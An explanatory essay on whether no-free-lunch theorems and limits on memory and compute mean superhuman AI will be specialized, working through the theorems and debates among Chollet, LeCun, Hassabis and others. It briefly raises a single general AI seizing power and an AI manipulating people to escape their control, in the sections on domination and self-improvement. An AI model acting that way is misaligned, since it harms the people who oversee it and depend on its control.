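# Do no-free-lunch theorems and finite model capacity mean that superhuman AI will be specialized?

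## The claim that specialization will return, and the steps it needs

Some AI systems are specialized, such as chess programs, while others, such as ChatGPT, can summarize documents, write computer code and generate images. A number of AI researchers expect specialized systems to regain the advantage as AI moves beyond human ability, so that the strongest system for any given task will be one built for that task. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which are proofs that all learning or search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. They also point out that every computer has limited memory and speed. Critics reply that the problems people actually face have so much structure in common that the theorems constrain little, but the limits on memory and speed need a separate answer. The question matters because many superhuman specialists might spread power more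 widely than a single superhuman generalist.

### Models, specialists and generalists

A *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Weights make up most of the model's *parameters*, the learned numbers that determine its output for each input.

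These numbers are set by *training*, in which software runs the model on examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage, pre-training, takes a general-purpose model through billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then adapt the result in a cheaper second stage that includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

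*Inference* is the use of the model after training. For example, someone asks for a travel itinerary, and the model computes one with the parameters it already has. Both training and inference use *compute*, which means computing resources or the amount of calculation they perform. Training mostly happens before release, whereas inference uses compute for every query, and more if the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

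A model faces two limits. The number of parameters limits its capacity, meaning how much knowledge and skill it can hold. The compute budget limits how much calculation can go into training it or answering a query. Engineers can increase capacity without proportionally increasing the compute per query, by building a model with a vast number of parameters and having each query use only a small share of them.

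A *specialist* is a system built or trained for one narrow group of tasks. A *generalist* is a single system meant to perform, or to learn, many unrelated kinds of tasks. The difference is a matter of degree. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the standard example of a specialist. Yet Bengio and colleagues class its third version as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks like predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped ones. By the definition above, it is still a specialist, because all those tasks concern molecular structure.

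Models also differ from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system can contain many models, and the same model can be used in many systems. This will matter when the argument moves from specialists to the number of separate AIs.

### Why the word is "return"

For most of the field's history, all systems were specialized. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trace how this changed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Engineers once wrote a separate algorithm for each sort of problem, such as finding the topics of documents or picking out shapes in images. Neural networks replaced these algorithms, at first with one design for images and another for sequences such as text. Later, the transformer proved able to handle all of them. Developers could then use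 the same design for every task, but they could still train a separate transformer for each one.

In November 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He could still describe the AI of the day as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Early in 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report that describes general intelligence as the combined ability of many AI services.

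*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from more than four years later, explains what replaced that picture (CAIS is short for "comprehensive AI services"). A reader of Drexler's report could easily imagine firms training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. That is affordable when training budgets are tiny, but very wasteful when adequate performance takes something like 10^25 calculations. Developers instead began to train one *foundation model* on broad data and fine-tune it cheaply for particular uses. In the post's invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation of it costs $1 billion. Automating ten tasks then costs $10 trillion from scratch, but about $1.01 trillion with a general model.

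The same post gives a reason specialists might come back. A generalist costs more to run on each query, so a firm that has fine-tuned one for translation will want to shrink it until it translates acceptably and does little else. A model that does a chief executive's job might need all its breadth. If specialization returns this way, the new specialists will be made by shrinking generalists, a method nobody used to build them in 2017.

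### The argument in six premises

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make the fullest recent case for specialists. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly worked at Meta. They do not number their steps, and the last step below is one that some readers take for themselves. Written out, the argument runs:

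1. No method of learning or search is best on all problems.
2. A model has a finite number of parameters, so the skills in it compete for room.
3. Compute is finite, so breadth costs performance.
4. These costs matter more above human level than they do below it.
5. So the best system for each task is a specialist.
6. So there will be many distinct AI systems.

In premise 1, Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that demands competence at everything computable, since no system could meet it. They also conclude from the theorems that any successful method works by making assumptions that fit the problems it will face.

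The support for premise 2 comes from experience with training one network on several tasks. Training on one task can improve performance on others that share its structure, but unrelated tasks can cause negative transfer, where training on one makes the network worse at another. This happens because the tasks together need more capacity than the network has, or because they push the same parameters in different directions.

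The paper supports premise 3 with a thought experiment. If a fixed amount of energy E is divided evenly among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. With a finite list of tasks the point is weaker but similar, because computation used to learn to fold laundry is not available for learning to fold proteins.

A forecast about superhuman AI needs Premise 4, which is easy to overlook. If breadth reduces performance too little to notice at human level, we can infer little about later systems unless that loss grows, or at least matters more, as ability rises. According to the paper, specialists improve along with everything else, and a system that concentrates on one narrow task can typically gain more than one that must also cover unrelated tasks. The paper uses chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet he is far weaker than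 the best programs. A generalist could therefore play at Carlsen's level, which is human level in the most generous sense, and still lose to a specialist every time.

Premise 5 uses these disadvantages to compare systems with equal resources. Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either task. They make an exception for a system that specializes internally, for instance by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) covers another case, in which a generalist has no avoidable error across a mix of tasks and therefore matches every specialist on each task in the mix.

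### Three separate routes to one conclusion

Writers on both sides tend to conflate premises 1, 2 and 3, which are separate. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, introduce the energy argument as another way to frame the no-free-lunch theorem. But the theorem doesn't assume a limited budget and would hold for a learner with unlimited memory and time. Even if one method were the best available on every problem that anyone cares about, a small model trained with it would still lack the capacity to learn them all. A model with enough capacity could still be too expensive to train or too slow to use.

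Answering one of the three arguments therefore leaves the other two unanswered. If the critics are right that real problems share enough structure for a single learning method to work nearly everywhere, premise 1 no longer supports specialization, but physics, Portuguese and plumbing still might not all fit into one model of a given size. A bigger model has more room but, other things equal, needs more compute. Any one of the three arguments would be enough to show that breadth has some disadvantage, but premise 5 also requires that disadvantage to be large enough to decide which system is best.

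Premise 6 needs more support than premise 5 provides, because premise 5 is about which system does a task best and premise 6 is about how many separate systems exist and who controls them. A network that routes queries to specialized parts is still one system, and one firm can own a thousand specialists. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* agrees that many AIs will be specialized but predicts that nearly all the important ones will descend from the foundation models of a few companies, since so few can pay the fixed cost of training one. *Economy of Minds* (2026) reports a small-scale result closer to premise 6. In a simulated market where AI agents bid for work, an agent with access to every tool failed to monopolize the market, and specialists kept winning auctions.

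### Who holds what

Chollet asserts premise 1 outright and concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, the human mind being specialized "in the problem of being human". Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University, is more guarded. He grants that the theorem covers bizarre tasks nobody wants done, and that AI as general as a person is possible, but he expects separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation, because in his reading of the evidence networks transfer skill well only between related tasks. LeCun and his co-authors would drop generality as a goal altogether and judge a system by how fast it learns new and useful tasks. (They want AI that can adapt to exceed people at any human task. A single system with that ability would be a generalist under the definition above, though they refuse it the name.)

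On the other side, Yudkowsky argues that the real universe is orderly, and that a mind that looks for patterns in it can succeed across a very wide range of settings. Humans, for example, evolved on Earth but can function on the Moon. Goldblum and colleagues give a measured version of this argument. They find that real datasets from unrelated fields tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program could reproduce much of their structure, and that neural networks favor simple patterns too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, concedes that any finite system must specialize to some degree. But in a public exchange with LeCun in December 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he maintained that brains and foundation models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher,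 objects to the usual image of the generalist. He argues that if an AI as general as a competent human did not know how to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold, or, if AlphaFold did not exist, start reading the literature and try to invent it.

### Why the answer bears on domination

Many people who fear an AI takeover imagine one general agent, or a few, pulling ahead of everything else. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson presents Drexler's report as an alternative. In the report's scenario, powerful AI consists of many services, often from separate firms, each with a job so narrow that the service is unlikely to seize the world to do it. Even learning how to do a task is a separate service from doing it.

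Drexler's critics doubted that the division would last. Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, agreed that separate services would probably come first. But he expected a single unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it, because in deep learning, systems trained as a whole had tended to beat systems assembled from designed parts. Another critic pointed out that if many services need similar faculties, merging them may be more efficient. Hanson thinks the dispute is about the size of the natural "lumps", meaning how wide a range of tasks is best handled by one system, and he compares it to an old dispute about firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Most scholars now don't expect this of unregulated firms, because a company gains by doing in-house what needs close coordination and buying the rest.

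If all six premises hold, they favor a *multipolar world*, in which power is spread over several independent AI systems or their owners, and even the strongest system would need others for much of its work. If premise 5 fails, a single generalist could be the best at every important task. If only premise 6 fails, one company or coordinating system could direct many superhuman specialists, and power could be as concentrated as under a single generalist.

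## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Premise 1, that no method of learning or search is best on all problems, comes from a group of theorems, mostly from the 1990s, that are all called no-free-lunch theorems but reach different conclusions. Some prove that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A version common in textbooks proves only that each method fails on at least one problem. The proofs are short and worth going through because they make the main assumption obvious, and a paraphrase can easily leave it out.

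### Prediction from examples

Suppose a program has to answer yes or no to whether a bowl of oatmeal tastes good, given three bits (zeros or ones) that record whether the bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses this example. Three bits allow eight different inputs. A *function* here is a complete list of answers, one for each input. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions, and one of them is the truth. The program sees the true answers for five inputs and has to predict the other three.

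Of the 256 functions, eight fit the five known answers, because each of the three unknown answers can still take either value (2^3 = 8). The table lists these eight functions and the scores that two different predictions would get if each function were the true one.

| True answers for the three unseen inputs | Number right if the learner predicts yes, yes, yes | Number right if the learner predicts yes, no, no |
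|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 3 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 2 |

Both columns of scores add up to 12, so both predictions average 1.5 right out of three. Every other prediction has the same average, because at each unseen input four of the eight functions give yes and four give no. The average is therefore 1.5 whether the learner makes its prediction by careful statistics, with a neural network or by tossing a coin. This holds whatever the five known answers were, so it also holds on average over all 256 functions.

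*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count in general form. If there are n inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen input, each answer occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, so any guess is right for a fraction 1/k of them. The paper's example has 19 inputs and 19 possible answers, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers for input 0, including the 0 that most people would guess, occurs in about 15 quintillion of them. One function that fits is the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19, which sends 0 to 9.

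Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described the result as a conservation law, in which good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error for as many possible truths as B does. The full theorem also covers learners that make random choices and truths that are partly random, such as a kind of oatmeal that tastes good 70% of the time.

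Wolpert's theorem concerns *off-training-set error*, which counts only inputs that were not among the examples. If the examples counted too, a learner that remembered them would beat one that forgot them. The theorem also assumes a suitable scoring rule. It holds when each answer is just right or wrong, but it can fail under other rules. For example, if the correct answers are numbers from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and the penalty is the square of the error, a learner that always guesses 5 does better on average than one that always guesses 0, even with no knowledge of the problem.

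The averaging itself is a more serious worry. If all 256 functions are equally likely, the five known answers contain no information about the other three, so nobody could learn to predict those. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), Rao and colleagues accepted Schaffer's law as true but found it relevant "only in a uniformly random universe". Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and describe the uniform average as in effect an assumption that learning is impossible. Read this way, the theorem is close to a tautology, since all learners must do equally well where learning is impossible.

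### Search for the best option

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search. A search program looks for one good option among many, such as a short delivery route or a strong bridge design, rather than predicting every answer. It tests one option at a time, measures its value, and uses all the results so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready assume the program has no information about the problem except the values it has found, and they ignore repeated tests of the same option.

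If all the ways of assigning values to options are weighted equally, every search algorithm has the same chance of having found any given sequence of values after a given number of tests. So any two algorithms have the same average score, whether the sequence is scored by its best value or in any other way. An algorithm that always steps uphill is, on average, no better at finding the highest point of a landscape than one that always steps downhill, and neither beats a random walk that avoids places it has already visited.

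In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) reports an explanation by Joseph Culberson that makes this less surprising. Picking a function at random from all possible functions is the same as rolling a die for each option when the algorithm first tests it, so the order in which the algorithm tests the options can't affect the rolls.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if n out of N options are optimal, any algorithm that never tests the same option twice needs (N+1)/(n+1) tests on average to find an optimal one. If one of eight options is optimal, the average is 4.5 tests.

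### The worst-case version

A different theorem often goes by the same name. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the version in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. For any learning algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions and is given examples of no more than half the possible inputs, there is some problem that another predictor could solve without error, but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of the answers wrong.

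Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves it as follows. Suppose the learner gets m examples drawn from 2m equally likely inputs, and a coin toss decides the true answer for each input. The learner sees at most m of the inputs, so at least half are new to it, and on those it is right half the time on average, whatever it does. Its average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Since this is an average over all possible sets of answers, at least one set must give an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that set is the hard problem. Because an error rate lies between 0 and 1, the learner's error on this problem must be more than 1/8 at least one time in seven.

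The proof uses coin tosses only to find one bad case. The theorem itself assumes nothing about how likely different problems are, so it avoids the main objection to Wolpert's and Schaffer's versions. It also measures error over all inputs, including those the learner has already seen. But its conclusion is much weaker. It shows that every learner fails on some problem, not how often each one fails or that all learners are equal. Sutherland adds that the hard problem depends on both the algorithm and the number of examples, so there may be no single problem on which the algorithm keeps failing however much data it gets.

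Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is the lesson worth keeping. In their words, there is "no universal data-only learning algorithm", meaning that no fixed rule from data to conclusions does well in every situation where some other rule does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves many similar results for learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, again with no assumption about which sequences are likely. In some of these settings, for every method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too, so methods can get better without end and none is the best. Premise 1, taken literally, is true in these settings and also when all methods are equal, although the two situations are very different.

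### Performance as a fit between method and problems

Wolpert complains that readers dwell on the uniform average and miss the formula behind it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) starts from the probability P(f) that the problem at hand is f. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all possible f, of P(f) times its performance on f. This sum is called an *inner product*. It combines a list that describes only the algorithm (its performance on each f) with a list that describes only the world (the probability of each f).

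Each column of scores in the table is a list that describes a prediction. If all eight functions have probability 1/8, both predictions average 1.5 correct answers. If instead the function with three yeses has probability 1/2 and the other seven have probability 1/14 each, "yes, yes, yes" averages 3/2 + 9/14, or about 2.14, while "yes, no, no" averages 1/2 + 11/14, or about 1.29. The columns are the same in both cases, but the first prediction does better in the second case because its highest score is on the most probable function.

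Wolpert and Macready describe the same thing geometrically. They treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every possible problem. The uniform distribution is an arrow along the diagonal, and the no-free-lunch theorem means that every algorithm's arrow makes the same angle with it. Any other distribution points in a different direction, and the best algorithm for it is the one whose arrow is most closely aligned with it. For example, researchers have worked for decades on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Wolpert presumes that they have arrived at algorithms that fit the kinds of maps they care about, even though nobody has written down how likely each map is.

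### What this means for choosing a method

Most people who train models use *cross-validation* to choose between learning algorithms. They hold back part of the data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the held-back part. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same data and the same candidates. One uses cross-validation, and the other uses *anti-cross-validation*, which keeps the candidate that does worst. Each procedure is a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, so it counts as a learning algorithm and the theorem applies to it. The two scientists therefore do equally well when their results are averaged evenly over all possible truths.

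Wolpert uses the example of anti-cross-validation, which nobody recommends, to show that even our confidence in testing ideas on new data depends on an assumption about which problems the world contains. He says nobody has managed to write that assumption down. Researchers don't dispute it, though they argue about almost every other assumption a learning algorithm can make. Wolpert also suggests a possible justification for cross-validation. Two algorithms with equal averages can still differ head to head, because A may beat B by a wide margin on a few problems while B beats A only narrowly on many. If cross-validation had A's kind of advantage over anti-cross-validation, a cautious person would have a reason to prefer it, but this is speculation so far.

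Wolpert agrees that the real world is not uniform, but denies that this makes the theorems irrelevant. He uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world, and argues that knowing P(f) is not uniform doesn't tell us which algorithm suits it. He supports this with a further theorem, which averages over all possible distributions instead of all possible problems. If one algorithm beats another under some distributions, it must lose by a corresponding amount under the rest. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that try to learn their assumptions from earlier problems. Wolpert and Macready conclude that structure in a problem justifies the choice of an algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm.

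Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by the move to averaging over distributions, because a uniform average over all distributions needs a defense just as much as a uniform average over all problems. They also think Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since anyone who says that all algorithms are equal has to justify the uniform average first. And they point out that cross-validation takes a list of candidates as well as data, and that the user's assumptions go into that list. Learning theory can show that cross-validation makes better use of whatever list it gets than anti-cross-validation does.

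This seems right to me as an answer about justification, but it moves the difficulty to the list.

According to most guarantees in learning theory, if a method chooses from a small set of candidate functions, its error on new data will probably be close to its error on the training data. Both errors may still be large if the set contains no good candidate. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the 19-number example. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b, including the one that sends every number to itself, and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the strange rule that sends 0 to 9. The two sets are equally small, so the guarantee is equally good for both, and only a prior preference for straight lines favors the first.

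A method can also fit its problems without anyone being able to explain why. McDermott argues that standard search algorithms have come to suit the problems people care about through intuition and trial and error. He quotes Thomas English: "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems." The theorems mean that no one can prove, without assumptions, that these algorithms will work, but they don't make the algorithms any worse at solving the problems they suit.

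### When all searches are equal

The original search theorem averages over every possible function. Schumacher and colleagues later found exactly which smaller sets give the same result. When all the functions in a set are equally likely, every search algorithm has the same average performance on the set if and only if it is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its inputs always produces a function in the set.

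Eight functions on three bits return yes for exactly one input, one function for each possible input. Shuffling a function's answers only moves the yes, so the set is closed under permutation, and every search order takes 4.5 tests on average to find the yes. If the function with its yes at 111 is removed, the set is no longer closed. A search that tests 111 last then takes four tests on average, while one that tests it first takes five.

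This sharper theorem applies to search but not to prediction. Suppose a learner has been told that exactly one of eight answers is yes, and the five it has seen are all no. It should answer no to the remaining three questions, because that will get two right, whereas answering yes to all three will get only one right.

Closed sets are extremely rare. Shuffling never changes a function's number of yeses, and it can turn any function into any other with the same number. A closed set must therefore contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of yeses. With eight inputs, that number runs from 0 to 8, so there are nine groups to include or leave out. This gives 2^9 − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets, out of 2^256 − 1, or about 10^77, non-empty sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint's general formula for the number of closed sets is 2^C − 1, where C is the number of ways to choose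 N things from N + K − 1, for N inputs and K possible values. Here N is 8 and K is 2, so C is 9 and the formula also gives 511.

This rarity is weak evidence about real problems because, as McDermott points out, nobody draws the problems of engineering or medicine at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which starts from the structure of real problems. In most of these problems, some options are neighbors, such as two bridge designs that differ by a centimeter, and the values of neighbors don't differ by the largest possible amount. Some shuffles of the values would put the best design next to the worst. A set of functions that excludes such jumps is not closed under permutation, so some search algorithms can do better on it than others.

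Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All search algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. In the three-bit case, this means the probability of a function may depend on how many yeses it has but not on where they are.

The following proof shows that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose that the functions f and g are shuffled versions of each other, but f is more likely than g. One algorithm tests all the inputs in a fixed order. Another tests them in a shuffled order, chosen so that it finds the same sequence of values on g as the first finds on f. If an algorithm scores 1 for finding exactly that sequence and 0 otherwise, the first algorithm's average score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so the first has the higher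 average.

But this kind of difference may be tiny, and may appear only under a strange performance measure. So when the condition fails, Igel and Toussaint promise only the possibility of a "free appetizer", rather than a free lunch. How much one method can gain over another depends on how much structure the problems have, which the theorem doesn't measure.

### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems involves parameters or compute, so they hold even for a learner with unlimited memory and time. Wolpert and Macready explicitly set aside the machine that runs the search and the time it takes, and count only the number of different options tested. Some of Belot's results apply even to methods that no computer could carry out.

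The theorems apply to specialists as much as to generalists. The two predictions in the table have the same eight scores in a different order, as does every other prediction, and none is broader or narrower than the rest. McDermott cites Schumacher and colleagues for the statement that "all algorithms are equally specialized", each to different functions. Over all possible problems, a chess program, a coin toss and a system that can learn a thousand games have the same average performance.

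The theorems also do not describe a trade-off between fields of work. McDermott stresses that each one compares functions on a single fixed set of inputs. Good performance at planning routes does not imply bad performance at fitting equations to data, because the two tasks involve different sets of options. One could combine these into a single enormous set, and the theorem would then apply to any algorithm that runs on it. But even there, the functions on which the algorithm does worse than random search need not be problems from any field. McDermott's example is vehicle routing and logic puzzles expressed over the same set of options. One algorithm could beat random search on both, and do worse only on functions that nobody will ever want to solve.

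## From the theorem to specialized AI

The no-free-lunch theorems are about averages over all possible problems, so anyone who uses them to predict that superhuman AI will be specialized has to add a claim about which problems matter. Chollet, Richards and LeCun do this in different ways, and Richards is the most open about how much of his view goes beyond the mathematics.

### From all problems to the problems people have

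Chollet argues from the theorem to specialization in two sentences of a 2017 essay, which the blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) excerpts. He says the theorem shows that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance "across all possible problems", and concludes that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can understand it only in relation to "a specific problem".

The first sentence is right if "across" means "on average over", but the second doesn't follow from it. In Wolpert's formula, an algorithm's expected performance depends on the task distribution, meaning how often each possible problem occurs. Some algorithms can beat chance whether that distribution contains only chess or a million different problems that have something in common. The theorem is a good reason to ask which problems an intelligence suits, but there could be a great many of them.

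Chollet also argues from observation. He writes that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialized, and his examples include Go programs, octopuses and people. But these differ greatly in breadth. A Go program only plays Go, while "being human" has come to include farming, tax law and spaceflight. If the word "specialized" fits both, we can't use it to predict whether future AI will be as narrow as the Go program or as broad as the person.

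Chollet used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, but he also gave other arguments. Mind Matters (2018) highlights his argument that most of what human intelligence achieves depends on tools supplied by civilization. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay, but replied that science speeds up because each advance supplies tools for the next. By 2019 Chollet had qualified his use of the theorem. He noted that "every possible problem" refers to a uniform distribution, and that the tasks relevant in our universe don't follow one. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in MIRI's reply to the original essay.

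Richards began a 2022 interview with the same theorem. He concluded from it that any learning algorithm must be either good at some things and bad at others or mediocre at everything. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) means being good at every possible task, mathematicians have proved it impossible. But he set aside the bizarre tasks that the proof also covers, and said of the tasks people want done that "we don't have a mathematical proof".

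Instead, he had an intuition that he suspected LeCun shared. He thought a system could be good at a very wide range of things, perhaps wider than a person's, but at some point its designers would have to decide where it should "place its bets". He doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

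Richards supported this with evidence from Gato, a single DeepMind network that learned to play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. He read the results as showing that training on tasks from the same domain still prepared the network for a new task better than training on everything did. This is expected if the total amount of training is fixed, because more of it is then relevant to the new task. The result doesn't show whether adding unrelated training to the relevant training does any harm.

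He also used specialization to argue against runaway self-improvement. An AI that is good at writing code might produce a better coder, but he saw no reason why the new system should also be better at protein folding, or at manipulating people to escape their control. The theorem can't support this argument. It doesn't imply that skill at coding comes at the expense of skill at persuasion, and language models have learned both.

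### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and definitions that cover everything computable are not achievable. Their energy argument is meant to show the same thing. As the number of tasks grows, each task's share of a fixed energy supply approaches zero.

The argument assumes that energy spent on one task does not help with any other. Suppose a learner has 100 units of energy, spends 60 on skills that every task needs, such as reading and arithmetic, and divides the other 40 evenly among n tasks. Each task then benefits from 60 + 40/n units, which is 64 with ten tasks, 60.04 with a thousand, and never less than 60.

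A specialist with the same energy can put all 100 units into its one task, which gives it an advantage of at most 40 units. It has no advantage if the tasks have everything in common, but if they have nothing in common, the energy the generalist can put into each task shrinks toward zero as tasks are added, as in the original argument. The result depends on how much the tasks have in common, and we can't work that out from the theorem or the energy argument.

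People also don't need a system that can do infinitely many tasks. The argument is a sound objection to a definition that demands competence at everything computable, but a list of all human occupations is finite.

Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about planning, or choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Even simple formal versions of planning quickly become intractable in the worst case. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments, goals and actions it has to handle. But a generalist can do the same for each problem it faces. If it plans both delivery routes and factory schedules, it can use a restricted method for each without ever having to solve an arbitrary planning problem.

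They also draw on biology and economics. A generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one, and competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly. Both analogies concern limited resources and selection rather than the no-free-lunch theorems. They support specialization where success depends on doing one thing extremely well. Selection can favor breadth where conditions keep changing or a customer wants many kinds of work from one supplier.

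### General and universal intelligence

LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to explore enough possible lines of play.

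Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The two terms mean the following:

- *Universal intelligence*, a term from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently across all computable environments, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- *General intelligence*, in Hassabis's sense, is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

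Universal intelligence is about how well a system performs, while general intelligence, as Hassabis defines it, is about what a system could learn if given as much time and memory as the task requires. Someone with endless time and notebooks who could learn any game would be general in this sense, even if they played most games badly at any given moment. Hassabis compares such a system to a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and describes brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines.

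Hassabis conceded that a finite system must specialize around the target distribution, meaning the mix of tasks it is learning. He then used LeCun's chess example against him. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, he argued, but people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered for LeCun's side in the February 2026 paper. They deny confusing the two terms and maintain that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They think it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think our intelligence feels general to us only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

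| Claim | Goldfeder and colleagues | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| A finite system must fit some target distribution | Accept | Accepts |
| With unlimited time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable | Doubt it, and think it beside the point | Accepts |
| Humans are general in a meaningful sense | Reject | Accepts |
| The best system for each task will be a specialist | Accept | Did not address it in this exchange |

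The exchange barely addressed the forecast in the last row. Hassabis's definition can't settle it, because even a 1980s home computer could run any program with unlimited memory and time. The share of all possible problems a system can handle doesn't settle it either, because every machine anyone could build would do terribly by that standard.

The history of invention is better evidence. Brains that evolved for one mix of tasks proved useful for a very different one, despite limited memory and time. But thousands of specialists, with the help of books and instruments, designed the 747, so this history shows that human learning is flexible without showing that one mind can hold every skill.

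*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that whether a system is general can be judged only after specifying the set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance, and the resources available. An unlimited set of tasks includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the set is limited, the choice of limit determines what "general" means. "Specialized" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks.

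Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general. If 1% of the tasks are replaced, the share that the system passes can change by at most one percentage point, so only a system that barely qualified could stop qualifying. A slight change to every task is more worrying, because the system could start failing at many of them. Specialists face this risk too. For example, a chess program may play much worse after a small change to the rules.

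### Counting functions

In an earlier podcast interview, LeCun gave a more mathematical argument for human specialization. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each is either on or off at any moment, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, assigns one of two answers to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks of this kind. The same calculation with three bits gives the 256 functions in the oatmeal example.

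A rough calculation shows how few of these functions a brain could compute. Suppose that a brain has 10^14 connections and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, and together they can compute at most that many functions. The exponent here has 16 digits. The exponent in the number of possible functions is 2^1,000,000, which has 301,030 digits, so the share that brains can compute is extremely close to zero.

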